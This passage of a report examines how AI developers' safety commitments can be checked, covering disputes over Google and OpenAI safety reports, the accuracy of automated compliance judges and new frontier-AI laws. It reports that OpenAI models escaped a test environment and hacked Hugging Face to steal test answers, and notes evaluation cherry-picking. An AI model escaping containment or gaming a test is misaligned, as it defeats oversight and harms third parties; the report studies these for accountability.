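The third reading is the weakest. Within days, anyone with the free Gemini app could use the model, which is hard to distinguish from a public release. If the label "experimental" were enough, a company could delay its report for as long as it kept the label. But the first reading adds a deadline that the White House text doesn't contain. The most accurate entry is therefore "met, about three weeks after public access", with a note that the promise set no date. This is unsatisfying because a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, but the problem is mainly the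 wording of the promise.

The dispute continued after the card appeared. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them, and no outside body had the authority to decide who was right.

A program could have found both dates, calculated the gap and flagged it the day after launch. It could also have extracted the word "experimental" from the announcement. But a person has to decide whether that word changes the company's duty, and whether a card contains enough about safety evaluations to count as the promised report.

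Google's "Deep Think" update of February 2026 raised a similar question about what counts as a new model. Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, the new mode scored 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That looks like a material increase, even if Google was right that the mode ran on the older model. According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had conducted additional safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. The promise she quotes is to run evaluations. Unless it also requires publishing the results, Google's statement is enough to score it as "met", though only on the company's word.

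### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The allegation against OpenAI concerns the meaning of one table in its *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025). The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. For each level, the table has separate columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards called for. A model with High cybersecurity capability can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

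The safeguards listed for such a model include protection "against misalignment" at the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model used inside the company might act against its developers' intentions, and that a model skilled at hacking could get around its restrictions.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and chose to be cautious. The card describes extensive safeguards against misuse by customers. For misalignment, it describes a system that monitors internal use after the fact, which OpenAI concedes would not be adequate for a formal report on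 safeguards for internal deployment.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In a note already in the card, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant that a model needs these safeguards only when it combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

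The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk. The safeguard, which is in a separate column, doesn't have that condition. It has a different one, large-scale internal deployment, which suggests that OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguard column when it wanted them. Nolan quotes an X post in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion.

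OpenAI's reading also has some support. The safeguard is presumably meant to address the risk described beside it, which requires autonomy. A second table in the framework lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any main category. If High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself, that entry would add little for cybersecurity, though it would still matter for biology and AI research.

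In April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in how the framework was interpreted, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, followed by the word "probably". It also called the framework unclear about the role of long-range autonomy. This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was confusing. But the post also described cybersecurity as the only category that clearly triggered the safeguards, and most of the doubts it raised were about whether autonomy could trigger them in other categories too.

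A detail in the same post weakens OpenAI's defence. The framework's section on misalignment lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the arguments a developer can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Low autonomy would then be a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have had to argue this formally. OpenAI's own reading would instead let it skip the requirement.

**The facts about autonomy.** Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it has no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, along with expert judgement. The rest of the card contains evidence in both directions:

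| Evidence in the system card | Suggests |
|---|---|
| The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security firm Irregular | limited autonomy |
| In simulated networks, OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency" | growing autonomy |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis | growing autonomy |

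The Midas Project adds that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't prove that the newer model could run a serious cyberattack by itself, but it makes "not yet triggered" a doubtful conclusion, because OpenAI can't reliably measure the condition it relies on.

The framework as written best supports "not met", and the record should mark that verdict as disputed. It should also include OpenAI's reading and the verdict that reading would produce, "not yet triggered". Whether internal use was "large-scale" still needs checking. The card describes a large-scale monitoring system covering all internal Codex usage, which suggests that it was, but doesn't give the number of users. OpenAI's promise to clarify the wording in future versions can't change the verdict for February 2026, when the April 2025 text applied.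 As the Midas Project argues, the company could have clarified it before the release.

There was no public ruling in the days after the allegation. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. The outcome is therefore recorded as "no known outcome", since an unannounced investigation may have been under way.

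The argument revived after a much more serious incident in July, which Nolan (2026) covered in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* OpenAI disclosed that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly operated independently for days.

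The verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex shouldn't change, because this doesn't show that the model had long-range autonomy five months earlier. But this case needs a new entry, because OpenAI's earlier defence is much harder to use here. The company was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and days of independent hacking look very much like long-range autonomy. If so, the misalignment safeguards applied even on OpenAI's own reading. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where those safeguards were.

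Several experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that the flaws used in the attack might not cover all severity levels, but this affects only the first criterion. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level but promised to publish a technical report after its review. Until somebody outside the company has those details, the verdict on the duty to halt is "no public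 evidence either way".

A program could have done much of the work in the February case. It could have retrieved the version of the framework in force on 5 February, extracted "High" from the card and "large-scale internal deployment" from the table, and found the passage where OpenAI concedes that its monitoring would be inadequate. It could also have flagged the note about ambiguous wording for a person to review, since developers rarely reinterpret their own policies in release documents. But a program that read only the safeguards column would have returned "not met" without noticing the dispute, and one that accepted the card's note would have returned "not yet triggered". Choosing between these answers meant deciding whether a phrase in one column limits a requirement in the next, and how much weight to give substitute tests for an ability that OpenAI can't yet measure.

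## How far automated verdicts can be trusted

People who read the same documents don't always reach the same verdict, which limits how well anyone can test a program. The usual test compares the program's verdicts with a gold set of human verdicts, which is only as reliable as the people who labelled it.

### How often people agree

Wang and colleagues had two people separately score all 480 company-indicator pairs for the White House commitments. The two gave the same score for 363 of them (75.6%). Wan and colleagues did the same with the 1,300 pairs in the 2025 transparency index, and their scorers agreed on 89.4%.

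Both teams used yes-or-no scores, so scorers who guessed would still have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The kappas below are estimates, which assume that each scorer awarded points at the rate of the published mean score.

| | White House study | 2025 transparency index |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.756 | 0.894 |
| Share of points awarded (assumed) | 0.533 | 0.407 |
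| Agreement expected by chance | 0.502 | 0.517 |
| Kappa (estimated) | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Companies gained an average of 9.71 points by replying to their draft scores, and the index's published mean includes those points. Using the mean from before those replies, about 31%, gives an estimated kappa of 0.75, so the assumption makes little difference.

The gap between the two studies probably comes mostly from how clearly each one defined what it was scoring. Wang and colleagues blame the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents, and they were still writing their criteria as they scored. Each of the index's indicators came with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. Seven of the index's 13 companies had also written an answer to every indicator.

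These agreement rates also limit what comparing a program with one person can show. Suppose every item has a right answer, and the two scorers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Then 75.6% agreement means each scorer was right about 86% of the time, and 89.4% means about 94%. A program that never made a mistake would match a single White House scorer on only about 86% of items, and a reviewer who used that scorer's labels as the gold set would report an error rate of about 14%. Both teams settled disagreements by discussion, which should have produced more accurate labels than either scorer's, but nobody knows by how much.

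Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong, for example because neither has seen the relevant document. After companies replied to their draft scores, at least 126 of the index's 1,300 scores changed, nearly as many as the 138 on which the scorers had disagreed. Some of those changes reflect new disclosures rather than scoring mistakes.

### Models against legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act from a developer's technical documentation. Almost no real documentation of this kind is public, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much, so the team generated it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each system, it then planned whether and how the system would breach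 one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit the plan. The team steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

Six people with legal training (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) labelled the excerpts, and three of them read each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5 and explained their scores. They also rated how plausible the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

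The experts' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with several raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. One expert tended to score well below the others and another well above. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786, but the team kept their scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. The worst disagreement was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which the three experts scored 1, 5 and 5.

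Ten models then got the same excerpts, the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions. Unlike the experts, they couldn't look anything up. The table compares their scores with the median expert score for each excerpt. "Too lenient" means the model gave a higher compliance score than the experts.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact match | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
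| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
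| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Weighted kappa penalises a small disagreement much less than a large one, so these values aren't comparable with the 0.51 and 0.78 above. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because a checker built on o3 mini would have missed many breaches but almost never wrongly reported one, whereas o3 was more often too strict.

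When Marino and colleagues ran GPT-4o without the text of the law, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654. A model judging a company's safety framework from memory would probably do even worse, because frameworks are less widely quoted than the AI Act and change more often. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" cut its average overestimate from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722.

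A further test, on 60 excerpts, checked whether a model could replace one of three human annotators. A model passed for an annotator if its scores were closer to the other two annotators' scores than that annotator's own scores were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none.

The best models of 2025 were therefore about as good at this task as a person with legal training. But the task was easier than checking a real company. Each excerpt was short and concerned a single article, and most had a defect that another language model had planted. A real system card is much longer, and its writers have a reason to present the company's conduct favourably. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also learn to word their documentation to get good scores from a model.

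Newer models would probably do better, but the more recent results come from different tasks. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a contest, published in November, in which AI assistants answered questions about the AI Act. The best scored around 90% or higher. Only two of the five specialised systems beat both general-purpose models in both parts of the contest, and the worst was about 30 points behind the best. The weaker systems' answers also sounded highly professional, so a reader couldn't have identified them by tone.

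*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) describes a task closer to checking commitments, in which models scored how similar AI safety documents were on a five-point scale. The models were off by one to two points on average, compared with less than 0.8 for every model in the main *AIReg-Bench* test. The suggested cause is a lack of scored examples and detailed criteria. The results of *EADC* (2026) also suggest that clear criteria help. Each of its compliance questions came with a reference answer and lists of what a response had to include and avoid, and the AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.82. That comparison covered only 36 responses, so the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.67 and 0.90.

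### Compliance checkers and coded rules

Many people already use automated tools to check compliance with the AI Act. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. The team also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and studied the 48 resulting reports.

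Ten of the 12 tools cover Articles 5 and 6, which determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. But only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out what the developer of a high-risk system must do. A clean result from one of the other tools is not evidence that a developer has met those duties, although a user could easily mistake it for that. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". None of the tools visibly checked whether the user's description of the system was complete or consistent.

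Some mistakes came from dropping a condition. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to its use by law enforcement. A program that shortens a company's commitment to fit a field could make the same mistake.

Given the same case and the same prompt, a chatbot built on ChatGPT wrongly called the system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it corrected its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected, but a company could presumably also get such a checker to drop a correct verdict by objecting. These are individual examples. Tao and colleagues didn't establish the legally correct answer for every report, so the study doesn't give an error rate.

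Ordinary code avoids that instability because it gives the same answer every time. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail rules. One rule compares a hash of the documents a chatbot draws on with the hash from the last risk assessment. If the documents have changed and nobody has repeated the assessment, the chatbot fails the check.

The harder problem was the Act's vague language, such as its demand for "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy calculate the share of attack tests a system must withstand:

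required pass rate = the larger of (minimum standard) and (rate the developer claimed − tolerated drop)

If the developer claimed 95%, the tolerated drop is 3 points, and the minimum standard is 90%, then the system has to withstand 92% of the tests. The record lists all three numbers with their sources, so anyone who disagrees with the verdict can see which one to dispute. Checkers could use the same approach for vague voluntary commitments.

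On two companies' systems, the rules caught all 12 problems a manual audit had found. In the larger case, this took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the program had flagged. The result is encouraging but rests on few findings. A method that catches only 78% of problems would have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. Paul and Nandy also don't say how many flags the reviewers rejected. And most of the rules need logs, prompts and test results from inside the company, which an outside checker doesn't have.

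### xAI at 80% and at 14%

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, which uses three language models to label how fully developers disclose information, gives xAI a score of about 80%. The 2025 transparency index gives it 14 out of 100. The automated score may be wrong, as the *Atlas* reports no comparison with human labels, but the two scores also differ in at least three other ways that could explain the gap.

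The first difference is the model each study examined. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, released that November, but they don't list which xAI models their pipeline scored. xAI's documentation may well have improved in between.

The rubrics also reward different things. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, and Mamirov and colleagues say the Grok 4.1 card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The index has only ten indicators in its categories for risks and model mitigations. Another 34 cover the data, labour, compute and other resources that go into a model, and xAI satisfied at most three of these. A further 36 cover what happens after release, which the Atlas mostly leaves out.

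The standard of evidence also differs. A company earned an index point only if two people found that it had disclosed something specific, such as its five largest sources of licensed data. In the Atlas, a disclosure counts as "detailed" if two of the three models rate it as substantive and specific. The paper doesn't explain how much of the available score a vaguer disclosure earns.

A more lenient rubric would raise every company's score, so it can't fully explain why the rankings also differ. Anthropic gets about 80% in the Atlas, level with xAI, but in the index it is in a middle group averaging 36 points. The later xAI model and the weight on safety could account for this, or some of the pipeline's verdicts could be wrong.

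The two scores therefore don't show that the Atlas is wrong about xAI, though no published evidence confirms its verdict. It would take little work to test this directly by running the pipeline on Grok 3, using documents from mid-2025, and having two people label the same passages with the same rubric. Until someone does, the 80% is an unvalidated measure of how much xAI writes about certain subjects.

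### When most flags are wrong

Even a checker with good measured accuracy can be wrong about most of the breaches it reports, because breaches are probably much rarer in practice than in a test set. Suppose a program makes 1,000 checks, and 40 of them involve a real breach. If it catches 90% of the breaches (36) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 960 checks (48), then 36 of the 84 cases it flags, or 43%, are real breaches.

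The program's overall accuracy is 94.8%, which sounds excellent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 96%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging a breach detector. Precision depends heavily on how common breaches are:

| Share of checks with a real breach | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 4% | 43% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 57% | 96% |

The last row roughly matches *AIReg-Bench*, where 57% of the experts' scores were 3 or lower. The same program would look highly reliable on that benchmark, but most of its accusations would be wrong if only 40 checks in 1,000 involved a breach. For 90% of its flags to be right at that breach rate, it could raise no more than four false alarms, a rate of 0.4%.

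This is a reason not to publish flags without human review, but the program would still be useful because reviewers would have 84 cases to read instead of 1,000. If they judged 90% of those correctly, they would uphold about 32 real breaches and five false ones, which raises precision to 87%. They would also wrongly dismiss three or four real breaches, in addition to the four that the program missed.

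### Three judges with the same blind spots

Taking a majority vote among several models is a common way to reduce errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task is very similar to deciding whether an evidence span supports an extracted value. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

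The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Mixing developers helped little, because errors were nearly as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

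Many of those sentence pairs were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too. But Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on an easier task where the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

With a correlation of 0.391, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. A simple way to estimate the effect on accuracy is to assume that each judge is right 90% of the time, and that the three share a single answer 39.1% of the time and vote independently otherwise. The majority is then right 94.4% of the time (0.391 × 0.9 + 0.609 × 0.972), with twice as many mistakes as if the judges were fully independent. Unanimous mistakes increase much more, from 1 to about 40 per 1,000 checks, so sending only split votes to a person would let most of the errors through.

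Marino and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from different companies, agreed with each other much more closely (a kappa of 0.92) than either agreed with the experts (0.775 and 0.730). Both models tended to be too lenient, so a majority vote among two such models and a stricter third would usually come out lenient.

Judges can also share a mistake because they see the same evidence, as the Atlas's three models do whenever the search misses a document.

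### Validating a checker

Anyone who wants to publish automated verdicts should first build a gold set of hand-labelled cases from the documents and commitments they will check. Two people should label the cases separately, using criteria written in advance, and publish how often they agreed before discussing them. Cases they still dispute after discussion should be labelled "disputed", because forcing them into "met" or "not met" would penalise the program for disagreeing with a label that may be arbitrary. Nobody should tune the prompt on the gold set, because the program would then score better on it than on new cases.

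A random sample won't contain enough breaches to measure the catch rate precisely. If 4% of checks involve a breach, a sample of 200 has about eight, and a program that caught seven of them could have a true catch rate from 47% to nearly 100%. The gold set therefore needs extra cases where a breach is likely or already known, such as xAI's release of a coding model above its own limit for lying. If the program caught 36 of 40 breaches, the range would narrow to 76–97%. The false alarm rate should still be measured on ordinary cases, since deliberately chosen ones may be unusually easy or hard.

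Each field and each kind of verdict needs its own error rate, with missed breaches and false alarms counted separately. The program also needs retesting whenever the underlying model or prompt changes, as the opposite verdicts from GPT-4o and GPT-5 show.

Every verdict should cite two passages as evidence, one from the version of the commitment in force at the time and one from the document about the company's conduct. If the verdict rests on a missing document, the search log takes the place of the second passage. The program should be given the text of the commitment each time rather than rely on memory. Wang and colleagues required both scorers to give a source and a quotation for every score, which is a good standard for programs too.

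A person should then review every "not met" before anyone publishes it, ideally with a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's decision. Reviewers should also recheck some of the cases that the program passed, but picking them at random is an inefficient way to find missed breaches. In the example of 1,000 checks, four breaches remain among 916 unflagged cases, and someone who reread 100 of those at random would have about a 63% chance of finding none of the four. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on commitments for which the program missed many breaches in the gold set.

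Finally, the company should see the draft verdict and the evidence for it, and have time to reply. Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had declined to take part, and allowed a week for a first response. The record should show whether a reply points to an existing document or discloses something new, because a new disclosure doesn't show that the company had met an earlier deadline. A person should judge the reply, because the chatbot in Tao and colleagues' example changed its verdict so easily. Replies are much more likely to correct false accusations than missed breaches, since a company has little reason to report a mistake in its favour.

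## Legal reporting duties and the limits of checking documents

Developers publish most of the documents a checker relies on voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them to publish some documents. Some blanks are therefore easier to interpret, because the absence of a legally required document is evidence of a breach. But the laws prescribe few formats, and much of the most useful information goes to officials rather than the public.

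### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", including companies that have only begun to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

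The law doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders who want to know whether it covers a company often have to rely on estimates that could be wrong by a factor of three or more. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

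A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models used inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the level of detail required. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

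If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so for up to a month the framework on its website may not be the one its staff are following. A checker who needs the version in force on a particular day may have to wait until it is published.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,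 or more than $1 billion in property damage.

This deadline is much clearer than the White House commitment at issue in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company can't easily delay its report by calling a public launch "experimental". It could still argue that the launch was primarily for evaluation, a purpose the law exempts.

The law forbids any frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a false sentence in a system card doesn't prove a violation without evidence of what the company knew when it wrote the sentence.

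Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A record should have a separate code for "redacted", because a redaction shows that the information exists and that an authority could ask for it.

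Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports or the summaries. The public will get only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, in a yearly report starting in 2027.

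Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that published no release report would break the law without facing this fine.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's law, often word for word, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the items required in the release report. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The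 maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It was therefore not yet enforceable in December 2026.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

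California and New York had both considered a similar requirement. California's lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York dropped its requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now only require a company to disclose how far outsiders were involved, so a company can comply by disclosing that none were.

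### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is the only one of the four items that has to be public.

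Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, the closest thing in these rules to a schema. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says the form is meant to serve as a model card, covering topics such as training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses.

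The Form also has an entry for training compute, which outsiders put much effort into estimating. But that entry is for the authorities, and the Code only encourages providers to consider publishing what they have documented. Under the safety chapter, signatories similarly send the AI Office their risk thresholds, evaluations, mitigations and reports of serious incidents, and publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU officials could therefore compare two companies field by field, while outside researchers would still have to search the companies' PDFs.

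The EU can impose much larger fines than the states, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over newly released models date only from August 2026.

### The first enforcement cases

The first big test of SB 53 was the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, three of whose four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

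OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The California Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General sued in November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. These were still allegations in early December, when the case was only weeks old.

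No penalty under SB 53 itself appears to have become public by then, including for the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. A compliance record should mark that allegation as unresolved and not treat the lack of a penalty as a sign that OpenAI complied.

### Which fields become comparable

| Item | Required by | Who can read it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output | California, New York | everyone | comparable |
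| Intended uses and restrictions | California, New York | everyone | free text |
| Capability thresholds and mitigations | California, New York | everyone, minus redactions | free text |
| Risk assessments and their results | California, New York | everyone, minus redactions | free text, in summary |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | California, New York | everyone, minus redactions | free text, could become a category |
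| Changes to the framework | California, New York | everyone, minus redactions | comparable date, free-text reasons |
| Risks from internal use | California, New York | state officials | free text |
| Critical safety incidents | California, New York | state officials | comparable date, free-text description |
| Training compute | EU | authorities | comparable |
| Training content | EU | everyone | a common template, largely free text |

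Almost all the information that is both public and comparable is administrative, such as release dates and supported languages. A program could extract these from the American reports without error, but they wouldn't help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous. The results of risk assessments matter far more, and a company can summarise those in a paragraph without giving a score, the number of questions or the settings. Researchers therefore still need the extraction methods they developed for voluntary documents when they analyse the mandatory ones.

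### What a document cannot prove

Readers can't confirm from a system card alone that a test ran as described. A system card might report that a model answered 61% of virology questions correctly with its safeguards switched off. Outsiders usually can't repeat that test because the questions may be private, the public product has its safeguards on, and the company may have tested an earlier version of the model. If someone did get a different score, any of these differences in questions, safeguards or model version could explain it. Checking the original result would take the log of the run and proof of which model produced it.

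Testing by outsiders before release is better evidence. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to do such testing with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But the public may learn the results only from the company's own card.

**Checking documents cannot establish that nobody left out an unfavourable result.** Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on a 200-question test of dangerous knowledge, and the company considers a score below 55% reassuring. A single run has about a 7% chance of scoring below 55%, but if the company runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run does so is about 50%. If the model card reported only a run below 55%, the score would be real and a program would extract it correctly.

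Under the STREAM reporting standard, companies should report the number of runs, which would reveal the problem, but that number also comes from the company. A ban on misleading statements deters this kind of selection only if someone inside the company reports it or an investigator gets the logs. SB 53 helps with insider reporting by protecting employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the authorities.

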